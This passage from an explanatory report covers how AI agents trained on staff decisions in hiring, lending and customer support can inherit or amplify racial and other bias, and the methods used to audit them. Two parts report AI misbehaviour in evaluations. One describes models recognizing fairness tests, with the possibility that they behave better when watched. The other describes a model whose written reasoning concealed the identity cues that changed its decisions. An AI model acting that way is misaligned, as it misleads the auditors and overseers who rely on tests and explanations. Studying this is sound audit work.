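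If an employer's model leans the way most models did in the two 2026 audits, that leaning may run against the bias in the employer's records. Suppose recruiters interviewed white applicants 10 percentage points more often than comparable Black applicants, and the employer fine-tunes a model that starts out favoring Black applicants by 2 points. Training on decision labels rewards agreement with the recruiters and nothing else, so with enough cases the recruiters' gap should win. With fewer cases, the starting point matters. A rough way to picture this is to treat the model's original leaning as if it came from m earlier cases, and the employer's log as n new ones:

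$$\text{gap after training} \approx \frac{n \, g_{\text{log}} + m \, g_{\text{model}}}{n + m}$$

In this formula, g is the gap in favor of white applicants, so it is 10 points for the log and −2 for the model. If the model's original leaning carries as much weight as 500 cases, the gap is zero after training on 100 cases, 4 points after 500, and 8.9 after 5,000. An employer that tested its agent after a small pilot could find no bias, then create a large one by training the same agent on the rest of its records. The formula simplifies real fine-tuning, where the weight of the original leaning depends on choices such as how long training runs and how much of the model it changes. An agent that only reads past cases in its prompt may keep more of its original leaning.

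Neither audit tested a model fine-tuned on an employer's decisions, so they can't show which influence is stronger in practice. But the comparison by Wang and colleagues shows that later training can change a model's preferences several times over, which suggests that the leanings found in these audits are not fixed.

A model's own bias and the bias in past hiring decisions are both likely to disadvantage disabled applicants. In the experiments with human employers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, disabled applicants received 41% fewer positive responses than others with the same qualifications, compared with 6% fewer from the models. An agent fine-tuned on decisions like those employers made would start with a small bias against disabled people and learn a larger one.

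## What does the evidence from customer support show?

A lender or employer mostly makes one decision about each applicant, but support staff can make several in a single conversation. They choose whether to answer, how soon, how politely and with how much effort. They may also pass the problem to someone with more authority, pay a refund or offer a goodwill credit (compensation the company does not owe). Two customers can get very different service even if the company marks both complaints "resolved".

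Ticket systems, the software companies use to track customers' requests, record some of these choices better than others. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the chat logs of Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site. The logs hold each chat's start and end times, the type of problem, how quickly staff responded, the customer's rating if there was one, and any later contact about the same problem. Tone and effort appear only in the transcript, so someone has to read or score it to measure them. The listed fields do not include refund amounts or goodwill credits, which a company may keep in its order or payment records. They also do not include the customer's ethnicity, so nobody could calculate an ethnic treatment gap from these fields alone.

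The bias an agent can inherit also depends on its job. An agent that learns from staff's written replies can copy their tone, but it never sees the messages they ignored. If it learns to sort incoming requests, it can copy staff's choices about whom to ignore, delay or escalate.

### Unequal service from human staff

Complaints on Twitter are public even when a company ignores them, so researchers can see who got no reply. In *Racial Bias in Customer Service*, Gunarathne, Rui and Seidmann analyzed more than 57,000 complaints to major US airlines, whose staff answered fewer than half. They compared customers whose profile pictures revealed their race, using methods that included facial recognition and text mining. Black customers were 12% less likely to get a reply than similar white customers, according to a summary by the University of Pittsburgh. If that figure is relative to the white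 reply rate, the gap was about five or six percentage points. Asian and Hispanic customers got replies about as often as white customers.

The gap disappeared when no picture revealed the customer's race. This is the best evidence that staff were reacting to race, because a difference in how Black and white customers complain should have affected replies with or without a picture. In *Racial bias in customer service*, Rui therefore recommends that airlines hide profile photos from staff. Removing the photos only from an AI agent's training data would do less, because names or wording could still serve as proxies for race, as in the redacted nursing notes.

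Customers can also get replies equally often but from different staff. Tang, Mishuris and colleagues (2024) studied 57,704 online conversations that patients of Boston Medical Center began in 2021 by asking for medical advice, in *Differences in Care Team Response to Patient Portal Messages*. In nearly all departments, a nurse reads incoming messages and answers or forwards them, sometimes to an attending (senior) physician.

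| Share of conversations with | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Any reply | 66.3% | 64.2% |
| A reply from a registered nurse | 34.1% | 27.5% |
| A reply from an attending physician | 16.7% | 22.7% |

Tang and colleagues then adjusted for patients' age, health, preferred language, insurer and neighborhood, and for the department and time of the message. Black patients were still 3.95 percentage points less likely than white patients to hear from an attending physician, and 3.01 points more likely to hear from a nurse. Hispanic patients were 2.32 points less likely than white patients to hear from an attending physician. The estimated difference for Asian patients was 2.11 points, but it was too imprecise to rule out a difference of zero.

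The researchers could not read the messages, so part of the gap may reflect what patients asked for or how they described it. They also knew of no research on whether patients benefit more from a physician's reply than from a nurse's. But a triage agent trained on these forwarding decisions could learn to reproduce the gap whatever its cause, and a hospital that checked only whether patients got an answer would miss it.

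Experiments with invented senders avoid unseen differences between messages. In 2015, Giulietti, Tonin and Vlassopoulos emailed 19,079 US school districts, libraries, sheriffs and other local offices for their study *Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services* (2017). Each email asked a simple question, such as when the office was open or what documents a parent needed to enroll a child. The researchers randomly assigned each email a typically white or typically Black sender name.

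The offices answered 71.7% of emails from white-sounding names and 68.0% of those from Black-sounding names, a gap of 3.7 points. Adjusted for local conditions, the gap was 7.4 points among sheriffs, 4.1 among libraries and 3.5 among school districts. The gap was not statistically clear among county treasurers, county clerks or job centers, where the samples were smaller.

The replies also differed in tone. Of the replies to white-sounding names, 73.5% addressed the sender by name or included a polite word such as "dear" or "thank", compared with 67.9% of the replies to Black-sounding names. The true difference in attitude may be larger, since the least friendly officials may not have answered Black senders at all. Replies to the two groups were about the same length and arrived about equally quickly, so the time stamps in a ticket system would not have shown the difference in tone.

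Six weeks later, Giulietti and colleagues emailed the same offices again, this time with a signature identifying the sender as a real estate agent. They wanted to test whether officials ignored Black senders because they assumed those senders were poor. The results suggest that prejudice mattered more than this assumption.

Private businesses show similar behavior. Sovern's *Report that Racial Bias Widespread in Customer Service* describes an experiment in which researchers sent requests for restaurant recommendations from 12 invented senders to about 6,000 US hotels and found clear racial discrimination in the responses. In *Racism in Customer Service*, published in Behavioral Scientist, the researchers add that such discrimination is often subtle and hard to detect.

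### An assistant trained on staff conversations

The best-documented case of a model learning from support staff is in *Generative AI at Work*. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024) studied a large company that sells business software to small US firms and answers their technical questions by chat. In 2020 and 2021, the company gave many of its staff an assistant built on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. The assistant suggested replies, which staff could send, edit or ignore.

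The assistant's developer fine-tuned it on past conversations, labeled with outcomes such as whether staff had solved the problem and how long the chat had taken. The developer gave extra weight to conversations handled by top performers, then trained the assistant further to favor replies that were empathetic and professional and pointed to the right technical documents. The assistant therefore learned partly by imitating staff and partly from measures of success, and nobody had to write down what made the best staff good.

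Brynjolfsson and colleagues had data on 5,172 workers and about three million chats. With the assistant, workers solved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth solved 36% more, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. Customer satisfaction barely changed. Before workers had the assistant, customers asked for a manager in about 6% of chats, and this share fell by almost a quarter. The researchers counted these requests because they had no data on actual escalations.

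The study also found some evidence that the assistant spread the habits of the best staff. The researchers compared the wording of high- and low-skilled workers on a scale where 1 means the same content. Similarity was 0.55 without the assistant and 0.61 with it. The researchers call this suggestive, because a change in what customers asked about could also make conversations more alike.

If top performers were more patient with some customers than with others, the assistant could have spread that habit too. The study does not test this. It breaks down its results by workers' skill and experience and by the type of problem, but not by the customer's race, gender or first language. Average satisfaction held steady, but it could have risen for one group and fallen for another.

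### How a success label can carry bias

An agent that imitates only a company's best conversations may still learn its staff's bias, depending on how the company decides which conversations are best. Customer ratings are an obvious choice, but they measure how the service felt to the people who answered the survey.

Customer ratings can rise without a clear improvement in how often problems are solved, as happened with Alibaba's own assistant. The company trained it on service chats, order details and customer information, and it suggests diagnoses and solutions to staff who handle refunds, returns and similar problems. Alibaba gave access to about half of 5,940 workers, chosen at random. Ni and colleagues found that access raised the average rating by 0.042 points on a five-point scale, though customers rated only about 15% of chats. Customers came back with the same problem within three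 days after 38% of chats, and access had no significant effect on that rate.

The same rating can also mean different things in different groups. Researchers whose article appears in InfoNegocios Miami's *People of color get so used to discrimination in stores* found that people from ethnic and racial minorities tend to rate poor service less negatively than white people do. An invented example shows what this can do to training data. Suppose staff serve groups A and B equally well, with 60 good chats and 40 poor ones in each group, and the company trains its agent only on chats with high ratings:

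| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good chats with a high rating | 48 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Poor chats with a high rating | 4 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| Poor chats as a share of the training data | 8% | 20% |

An agent that can tell the groups apart and imitates these chats will serve 8% of group A and 20% of group B poorly. Staff treated the groups alike and served 40% of each poorly. Both groups therefore do better with the agent, but it creates a gap between them that comes entirely from the label.

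Short handling time can be a worse criterion for choosing training examples. Suppose a proper solution takes 12 minutes for a customer in group A but 20 for one in group B, because many members of B are writing in a second language. Staff solve 80% of each group's problems and brush off the remaining customers, which takes four minutes in either group. If the company trains only on chats shorter than 15 minutes, 80% of the examples from A will be solutions, but all of the examples from B will be brush-offs.

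Requiring that staff also solved the problem would remove the brush-offs but leave the agent with no examples from B. The developer in *Generative AI at Work* used both kinds of label, which offers some protection. But companies have to infer whether a problem was solved. Alibaba treats a repeat contact within three days as a sign that it was not, so a customer who gives up is counted the same way as one who got help.

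Choosing the best workers instead of the best chats doesn't remove the problem, because a worker with a high average can still serve some groups worse than others. Suppose one worker solves 95% of problems for group A and 75% for group B, and B makes up a fifth of customers. That worker's average is 91%. A colleague who solves 88% for both groups ranks lower, so a developer that gives extra weight to the top performer brings a 20-point gap into the training data.

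The ranking may also depend on which customers a worker gets. At the software company, chats went to whoever was available, so strong and weak workers probably served a similar mix of customers. Taobao's system uses workers' past performance when it matches them with customers, so Ni and colleagues warn that stronger and weaker workers may face different tasks. If customers from one group more often reached low-rated staff, a filter for top performers would keep fewer examples from that group.

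Some companies use language models to grade conversations. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tests whether these grades change with the worker's apparent gender or religion. It also warns that a customer's tier (such as standard or premium) or emotional tone can unfairly affect the worker's grade. A company that chose training examples by these grades might discard the best examples of how to help angry customers.

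### Audits of support agents

Recent audits have found that AI agents serve some customers worse than others, mostly because of how those customers write or speak. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. They used rule-based software to rewrite Amazon's published example questions in five English dialects, and also varied the punctuation and added typing errors, which produced 720 prompts. Rufus gave incorrect answers significantly more often to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to the standard American versions.

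Much of the trouble came from questions that omitted the verb "to be", as African American and Singaporean English often do ("This jacket machine washable?"). When a question about a specific product left out "is", Rufus failed to answer 69% of the time (25 of 36 prompts) and searched for other products instead. When the question included "is", Rufus answered incorrectly 6% of the time (6 of 108). Software wrote the dialect versions, so the audit measures how Rufus handles certain wording, and real speakers may phrase their questions differently.

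*Lost in Simulation*, a 2026 study, had real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria work through simulated retail support tasks with an AI agent. Speakers of African American Vernacular English succeeded less often than speakers of Standard American English, and the difference grew with age. Companies often test agents on customers simulated by a language model, but the study found that these were especially poor stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Such tests could therefore miss the customers the agent serves worst.

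Voice agents can also serve customers less well in some languages than in others. In *τ-Multilingual* (2026), they completed 18.8 percentage points fewer support tasks in Korean than in English, and 9.5 points fewer in Mandarin. Results in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi did not differ significantly from English. Text-based systems completed 82.0% of the Korean tasks, compared with 40.9% for voice agents, although the two also used different models. *τ-Voice* (2026), a related benchmark that includes varied accents and background noise, warns that voice agents may systematically underserve callers with non-standard accents or speech impediments.

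These failures differ from the bias that an agent could inherit from staff. Rufus had trouble understanding a question, whereas the airline staff presumably understood the complaints they ignored. An agent could understand every customer and still offer some of them less. Tests that change only the customer's name would be better at finding that kind of bias, but they have concentrated on other fields. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), for example, covers hiring, lending and medical triage.

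No published audit appears to compare a support agent with the staff logs it learned from. There is good evidence that human staff serve some groups worse, and some evidence that models pick up the habits of support staff, but the two kinds of evidence come from different organizations. The claim that a support agent learns unequal service from staff therefore rests on reasoning about how imitation works and on experiments in other fields, such as the one that added known bias to mortgage decisions. A direct test would require each customer's group, or a reliable estimate of it, linked to their refunds, credits and transcripts, which companies may store in separate systems.

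## How can changing who the person is reveal the bias?

If an agent consistently gives a different answer when only the applicant's identity changes, identity affects its decisions. Collier used this test at St George's when he had one application scored twice, and an organization can repeat it on an agent as often as it likes. The organization can't run the test on its decision log, because staff decided each case once, for one person. To find out whether the log is biased, an analyst has to compare different people and decide which of them are comparable.

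### Comparing different people in the log

The most common method is regression with controls. The analyst fits an equation such as

$$\text{approved} = \alpha + \beta X + \gamma G + \varepsilon$$

X stands for the recorded facts, such as credit score and income. G is 1 for members of group B and 0 for members of group A, and ε is the variation the equation doesn't explain. The coefficient γ is the estimated difference in the chance of approval between members of B and members of A with the same recorded facts. If γ is −0.03, the estimated treatment gap is three percentage points, with members of B less likely to be approved.

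The estimate can't be trusted when staff saw something relevant that X omits. At the retailer whose staff refunded every claim that included a photograph, a regression that left out the photographs would show a 30-point treatment gap, even though staff were fair. Adding controls can cause the opposite error, hiding real bias. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives the example of redlining, which an analysis that controls for neighborhood would miss.

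Matched comparison tests for bias one person at a time. In a version called situation testing, the analyst starts with someone the lender refused, say a woman, and finds the k women and k men in the log whose files are most like hers. If the lender refused many more of those women than of those men, her refusal may have been discriminatory.

The weakness of this method is that similar files are not identical. In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) tried it on 5,000 simulated loan applications, 1,712 of them from women. The simulated bank approved anyone whose salary plus five times their account balance exceeded $225,000, so men and women with identical finances always got the same decision. With k set at 15, situation testing still flagged 55 women. In those comparisons, the women averaged $224,800 on the bank's formula, just below the cut-off, and the men averaged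 $227,900, just above it. A larger k brings in people who are less alike, and at 250 the method flagged 204 women. If k were large enough to include everyone, the comparison would give the raw gap between men and women.

Alvarez and Ruggieri object to comparing a woman with men who have the same finances, as situation testing does, because in their simulation being a woman lowers a person's salary and balance. Their alternative, counterfactual situation testing, estimates what each woman's finances would have been if she were a man, using an assumed model of cause and effect. For example, a woman with a salary of $35,000 and a balance of $7,048 becomes a man with a salary of $50,796 and a balance of $13,852. The analyst then compares the women most like her with the men most like the man she would have been.

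With k set to 15, this method flagged 288 women, including all 55 from before. In the additional cases, the bank had refused 99% of the men who resembled the woman, but only 5% of the men who resembled her male counterpart. The bank's rule hurt these additional women because of earlier inequality. Since the bank applied that rule to everyone, it did not treat them worse than men with the same finances.

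The count also depends on the assumed model, which was correct here because the researchers had written the simulation. An analyst with a real log can't be sure the model is correct. When the researchers applied their own admission rule to 21,790 real law school applicants, the two methods found very different numbers of cases for race (33 and 256) but almost the same number for gender (77 and 78). Testing one attribute at a time can also miss people. When the researchers tested race and gender separately, only eight non-white women showed signs of discrimination on both, compared with 130 when they tested for discrimination against non-white women as a group.

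If the log records whether borrowers repaid, the analyst can run the economist Gary Becker's outcome test, which compares repayment rates among approved borrowers. If those from group B repay more often than those from group A, the lender may have held group B to a higher standard.

An outcome test can mislead because it compares average borrowers, while the lender's standard affects the marginal ones, who only just got a loan. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) illustrates this with police searches. Suppose each white driver has either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, each Black driver has either a 1% or a 50% chance, and officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. Searches then find contraband on 75% of the white drivers searched and 50% of the Black drivers searched. An outcome test would suggest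 that officers search Black drivers on weaker evidence, although they apply the same rule to everyone.

The British loan study avoided this error by estimating profits from marginal applicants, but it could do so only because applicants were assigned to examiners at random. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, offer a test that doesn't require random assignment. They prove that if one group has a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate than another, the lender held the first group to a higher standard. The proof requires that group's share of applicants to steadily rise or fall as the likelihood of repayment increases. This was approximately true in their data on lending, law school, bail and police stops.

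The condition can fail if one group's prospects vary more than the other's. In one example, a lender approves everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. The more varied group still has a lower approval rate, 38% against 50%, and a higher repayment rate, 67% against 62%.

In the earlier examples, the combined check would point to bias by the loan officer who set a higher bar for group B, because that officer approved fewer of its members and those approved repaid more often. The officer who turned away one in three qualified B applicants at random left both groups with the same repayment rate, so an outcome test would miss the bias. Refund logs seldom contain an outcome, so a retailer can usually use only regression and matching.

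### Running the same case twice

An agent makes the comparison easier, because an auditor can give it the same case twice, changing only the signs of group membership. The auditor draws cases at random from the log and runs both versions of each through the agent. Real cases are better than invented ones. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 changed its decisions more often on 300 cases built from real criminal records than on synthetic ones.

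A name can suggest social class as well as race. In Morla and colleagues' benchmark for hiring, lending and triage, the impression of class that names gave tracked the impression of race. Using many names for each group reduces the influence of any single name, but it can't separate race from class. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), Tonneau and colleagues sent models 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group could change both the size and the direction of the measured bias. An auditor who has tested only names therefore can't assume that a dialect or a place of birth would have the same effect.

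A test that changes who the person is has to keep everything else the same, which is difficult. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) warns that a language model asked to write the altered versions may add stereotypes, and recommends that people review a sample. Vohra and Ravikiran made a subtler mistake in a side test of their hiring audit by putting the two groups of names on different applications. Rewording the instructions seemed to bias the models against Black applicants, with a difference of 0.32 points on a five-point scale, but the effect shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared names on the same applications.

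The auditor also has to know how often the agent's decisions change when the trait being tested stays the same. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, notes that models can give different answers to the same prompt even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Its control replaces a patient's name with another from the same race and gender, such as Keisha with Aaliyah. If decisions change as often after that swap as after a change of gender, the test has found instability or a reaction to particular names, not gender bias.

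The gap between the highest and lowest scores tends to grow with the number of groups compared, even when the differences are only noise. Two fair dice differ by about 1.9 on average, but the highest and lowest of six differ by about 4.1. Morla and colleagues overlooked this in an early draft. They divided the spread in scores across six groups by the difference between two repeated runs and took the result, about 2.4, for a substantial disparity. They later proved that normally distributed noise alone would give a ratio of about 2.25.

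Once the runs are complete, the auditor compares the two versions of each case. Suppose 1,000 pairs give these results:

| | Version B approved | Version B refused |
|---|---|---|
| Version A approved | 470 | 60 |
| Version A refused | 30 | 440 |

The agent approved 53% of the A versions and 50% of the B versions, a gap of three points. The 910 pairs with matching decisions add nothing to the gap, which comes from the 60 pairs where only A got approval and the 30 where only B did. If identity made no difference, each of those 90 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

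$$z = \frac{60 - 30}{\sqrt{60 + 30}} \approx 3.2$$

Chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than 0.2% of the time. If the auditor had instead given the agent 1,000 A cases and 1,000 unrelated B cases, the same approval rates would give a z of only 1.3, which chance could easily produce. Pairing makes the bias easier to detect because the ordinary differences between cases cancel out.

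The result shows that the agent treats the two groups differently, but not whether it does so more than the organization's staff did. The gap could plausibly be anywhere from roughly one to five points. The auditor would need about 7,000 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gap, assuming the same share of pairs received different decisions.

Some of the 90 split pairs would differ even if the auditor ran the same version twice, so the splits can't all be attributed to identity. This inconsistency can also hide a real gap. If an erratic agent produced 165 pairs that favored A and 135 that favored B, the gap would still be three points, but z would fall to 1.7. Running each version several times and averaging the results reduces this noise. Each case should still count as one result, because ten runs of 100 cases contain less information than 1,000 different cases.

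An auditor should also compute the gap separately for each kind of decision, since opposite gaps can cancel out when combined, as they did across positions in the pymetrics data. The auditor should then correct for the number of comparisons.

### What changing a name leaves out

The retailer's agent that saw only postcodes would pass a test that changes the customer's name, because it never sees the name. Yet it grants refunds to group A 10.8 percentage points more often than to group B. The auditor could change the postcode too, but would first have to decide whether a postcode is part of who the customer is or part of the case.

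Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, give one answer. Their definition requires a decision to stay the same if the person had belonged to another group and everything that depends on group membership had changed accordingly:

$$\Pr(D_{g} = d \mid x, g) = \Pr(D_{h} = d \mid x, g)$$

In this equation, g is the person's actual group, h is any other group, and x is the other recorded facts. The left side is the probability of decision d for the person as they are, and the right side is the probability of d if that person had belonged to group h. To calculate the right side, an analyst uses what is known about the person to infer the background factors that group membership does not influence, changes the group to h, and recalculates every fact that depends on group membership.

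Kusner and colleagues give an example from car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by color will overcharge that group. Changing only the race on the form would not reveal the bias, because the insurer ignores race and the price would stay the same. Under Kusner and colleagues' definition, changing the driver's race also changes the likely color of the car, and therefore the price. The definition counts the pricing as unfair for that reason.

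A person's group membership can affect a decision in several ways, and sometimes only some of them seem unfair. Path-specific fairness lets the analyst choose which of these paths to test. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, explain it with a diagram of college admissions. In the diagram, race affects educational opportunity. Opportunity affects the test score both through how well prepared the applicant is and directly, because some applicants get coaching for the test. The score affects the admission decision, and race may also affect the decision directly. A college might accept differences that arise through preparation but not those that come from coaching.

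Suppose a college ignores race and judges applicants only by their scores. An applicant from a disadvantaged group scores 70. With the opportunities typical of the other group, the applicant would have gained ten points from coaching and another ten from better preparation.

| What changes along with the applicant's race | Score | Pass mark 75 | Pass mark 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 70 | Refused | Refused |
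| Coaching, but not preparation | 80 | Admitted | Refused |
| Everything that race influences | 90 | Admitted | Admitted |

With a pass mark of 85, the college passes the name test and the path-specific test but fails the counterfactual fairness test. With a pass mark of 75, it passes only the name test.

The last two rows require numbers that nobody can observe directly. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that an analyst must choose which imagined worlds to consider and how closely they should resemble the real one. Enforcing these definitions can also do harm. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that, for a college that values both graduation and diversity, policies built to satisfy the definitions almost always produce fewer graduates and a less diverse class than the college could otherwise achieve. This is a reason not to use the definitions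 as decision rules, but an auditor can still use them to find out how a group's disadvantage reaches the decision.

### Can race change while everything else stays the same?

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, objects to defining discrimination by comparisons that change only a person's race. Her title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy wears white makeup to find out how New York treats a white man. Paired tests follow the same logic, since they change the signs of race and keep everything else about the person the same.

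In her view, this confuses race with its signs, such as skin color or a name. She holds, as most scholars say they do, that racial categories came out of a history that includes slavery, colonization and segregation. That history also shaped where people live and what others assume about them, so she argues that an experimenter can't add race to an otherwise identical person. Race also affects how people read the other facts in a file. *Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt, 2026) gives an example from later work by Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, in which a prosecutor reads about an arrest in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. A Black arrestee seems "expected" there and a white one "unexpected", so the same location means different things depending on the arrestee's race.

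Kohler-Hausmann concludes that measuring a difference can't by itself establish discrimination. Establishing it also requires an account of what the racial category means in a society and a moral theory of fair treatment. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) applies a similar objection to causal diagrams. An arrow from sex to choice of university department implies that sex would still be the same thing if it had no influence on that choice. The paper compares sex to religion, whose beliefs and practices are part of what it is rather than effects of it.

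Some researchers reply that a study can change the decision-maker's perception of race without changing anyone's race. This approach suits an AI agent because the file is its only information about the person. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) note that such studies could support or discredit claims in court, so it matters a great deal whether the effect of perceived race is the same thing as discrimination in law. Another reply, from Sen and Wasow, treats race as a bundle of traits and studies one trait at a time. This gives each experiment a clear meaning but leaves out the effect of the whole bundle.

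Leavitt rejects an assumption that he finds on both sides, that a causal effect of race must hold everything else equal. He defines the effect on one decision-maker as

$$y(1, v) - y(0, v')$$

where y is the decision, 1 and 0 are two racial groups, and v and v′ are the other facts in each file. A name test makes v and v′ the same. A test can also draw v and v′ from the facts typical of each group, or hold some facts fixed and let others vary. All of these are causal effects, and a researcher has to choose among them according to the question. When Leavitt reanalyzed an experiment on election candidates, Hispanic voters showed no clear preference for Hispanic candidates with everything else equal, but did prefer them when associated traits varied too.

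This framework explains how the postcode agent can be both fair and unfair. The effect of group membership is zero if both versions of a case have the same postcode, and 10.8 points if the postcodes follow where each group lives. But letting more facts vary doesn't always make a test better. A lender that treats equally strong files alike will show a gap if one group has fewer strong files, as in the first of the two invented lenders. Leavitt's approach clarifies which effect a test measures, but the auditor still has to argue that this effect is unfair.

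It makes sense to run at least two tests on an agent that learned from staff. One changes only the name. The other also changes the postcode, languages and similar details to match the new identity, but keeps the facts that should decide the case, such as the damage to a product. If the agent's decisions differ only in the second test, it is probably using those details as proxies for identity. Kohler-Hausmann's objection is a good reason not to treat a name test that finds no difference as proof of fairness. It is a much weaker reason to excuse an agent that pays one customer and refuses another with the same damaged product, since few people would call that fair on any account of race.

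### Do the results hold outside the test?

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) ran an early, broad audit of a language model in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. They used a model to write 70 yes-or-no questions, including customer service decisions such as whether to approve a refund, accept a return or honor a warranty. They filled in each question with 135 combinations of age, race and gender, which made 9,450 prompts, and recorded the probability that Anthropic's Claude 2.0 gave to "yes".

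Without special instructions, Claude 2.0 tended to favor women, non-binary people and non-white people, and to disfavor people over 60. The racial effects were smaller when only a name suggested race. Instructions such as telling the model that discrimination was illegal removed most of the differences. Claude 2.0 is now several generations old, so the method is more useful today than the results.

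Those questions were only about a paragraph long, and a short test can miss bias that appears in actual use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) confirmed that instructions against bias worked in simple hiring tests. They then kept the instructions and added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture. Mistral Small, an open model, went from a two-point difference in interview rates to an 11-point difference in favor of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points with material from Meta's careers pages.

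The gaps were hard to predict. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Whenever a bias appeared, it favored Black and female candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's pages caused the bias, but removing that language made little difference.

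Reading a model's explanations did not reveal the bias either. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned either. A manager reviewing those explanations one at a time would have had no reason to object. The study covers only two races and two genders, and even its longer prompts usually lacked a detailed job description, so it doesn't establish how large the gap would be at any real employer. Still, it shows that an auditor should test the agent with the full instructions and documents it uses at work.

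A model might also behave better because it recognizes a test. Vohra and Ravikiran asked five current models to rank four applications at a time. When the applications were identical except for names that suggested different races, the models always ranked them equal. The researchers then asked the models what the request was for, and 89% of the time they described it as a test of fairness or bias.

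The models ranked applications equal when they differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, just as they did when only the person's identity changed, and they called both kinds of request bias tests equally often. So the equal rankings may not be concealment, because treating otherwise identical files alike may be the correct answer. But such a test can't distinguish a fair model from one that is unfair whenever the files differ in other ways.

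In a disguised version, the applications differed in quality, and the researchers balanced race and quality across many sets of four. When the models answered in their own words, only 2% of answers described the request as a fairness test. When they chose from a list of possible answers, 70% of answers did. The list itself probably suggested the idea, because the figure was 74% for sets that didn't vary race.

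Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons between groups, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When models rated hiring applications one at a time, Black-sounding names had a slight advantage of 0.047 points on a five-point scale. When models ranked applications, being first on the list moved an application up by 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to that of any group of names. An auditor should therefore shuffle the order whenever an agent ranks people.

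To find out how small a bias their test could detect, the researchers added artificial biases of known size. They recovered an added bias of half a place almost exactly, but could not reliably distinguish a tenth of a place from zero. Any auditor who finds no gap should run a similar check, because a weak test would miss a real gap.

An agent that sees nearly identical files side by side may recognize that it is being tested, which is a strong reason to distrust such tests. This is less of a problem when each version runs in a separate session, because the agent never has the other version to compare. The agent might still notice that a file looks artificial, which is another reason to use real cases. If it behaves better when it notices, the test will understate the bias, so a gap between the results for the two versions is stronger evidence of bias than the lack of a gap is of fairness.

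### Why the whole case matters

Most audits test a single decision, but an agent may take several before a customer gets an answer. Suppose a refund agent first decides whether a claim is complete, then whether it falls within the policy, and finally whether to pay. At each step, 90% of the group A claims that reach it pass, and 80% of those from group B. The impact ratio at each step is 0.8 / 0.9, or 0.89, which is above the warning line of 0.8. For the whole case, however, the pass rates are

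$$\text{A: } 0.9^3 = 72.9\% \qquad \text{B: } 0.8^3 = 51.2\%$$

The overall ratio is 0.70, and a gap of 10 points at each step has become one of 21.7.

The calculation works because each rate covers only the claims that survived the previous step. An auditor who tests each step separately on the full set of claims can't multiply the results this way, because the steps may reject the same claims or different ones. With the same pass rates of 90% and 80%, the overall result could be any of these:

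| Which claims the three steps reject | Group A passes | Group B passes | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same ones each time | 90% | 80% | 0.89 |
| Unrelated ones | 72.9% | 51.2% | 0.70 |
| Different ones each time | 70% | 40% | 0.57 |

An agent's earlier steps also affect its later ones. If it asks members of one group for more documents, some will give up before it reaches a decision, and others will send something that helps or hurts their claim. Even tests designed for agents can miss these effects. In the benchmark by Morla and colleagues, every test is a single call to a model. The model can ask for one more piece of information before deciding, but it never receives it. The results from 7,909 decisions include a small disadvantage for white male names in some hiring tests, but they don't show what happens when one choice leads to another.

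To test whole cases, an organization needs a copy of its system in which the agent can search records, write to customers and issue refunds without affecting anyone. The new identity has to appear everywhere the agent might look, including the account, old emails and delivery addresses, or the agent may react to the mismatch between records. Someone also has to answer the agent's questions, but simulated customers can be poor stand-ins for speakers of some dialects. The auditor should compare refund amounts, requests for documents and time taken as well as the final decision, since two customers may both get refunds after very different treatment.

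If changing the customer's identity throughout a case produces a gap in outcomes, the auditor can look for its source by replaying the case and changing the identity at only one step. Morla and colleagues define the disparity of a single component this way but have not yet measured it. The gaps at separate steps may not add up to the total gap, because a claim that the agent rejects at the first step never reaches the second.

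## Can the agent be more uneven than the people it copied?

An agent that learns from biased decisions can narrow the staff's treatment gap, copy it or widen it. It amplifies the bias if its own gap is larger than the staff's on the same cases:

$$\text{amplification} = \text{agent's gap} - \text{staff's gap}$$

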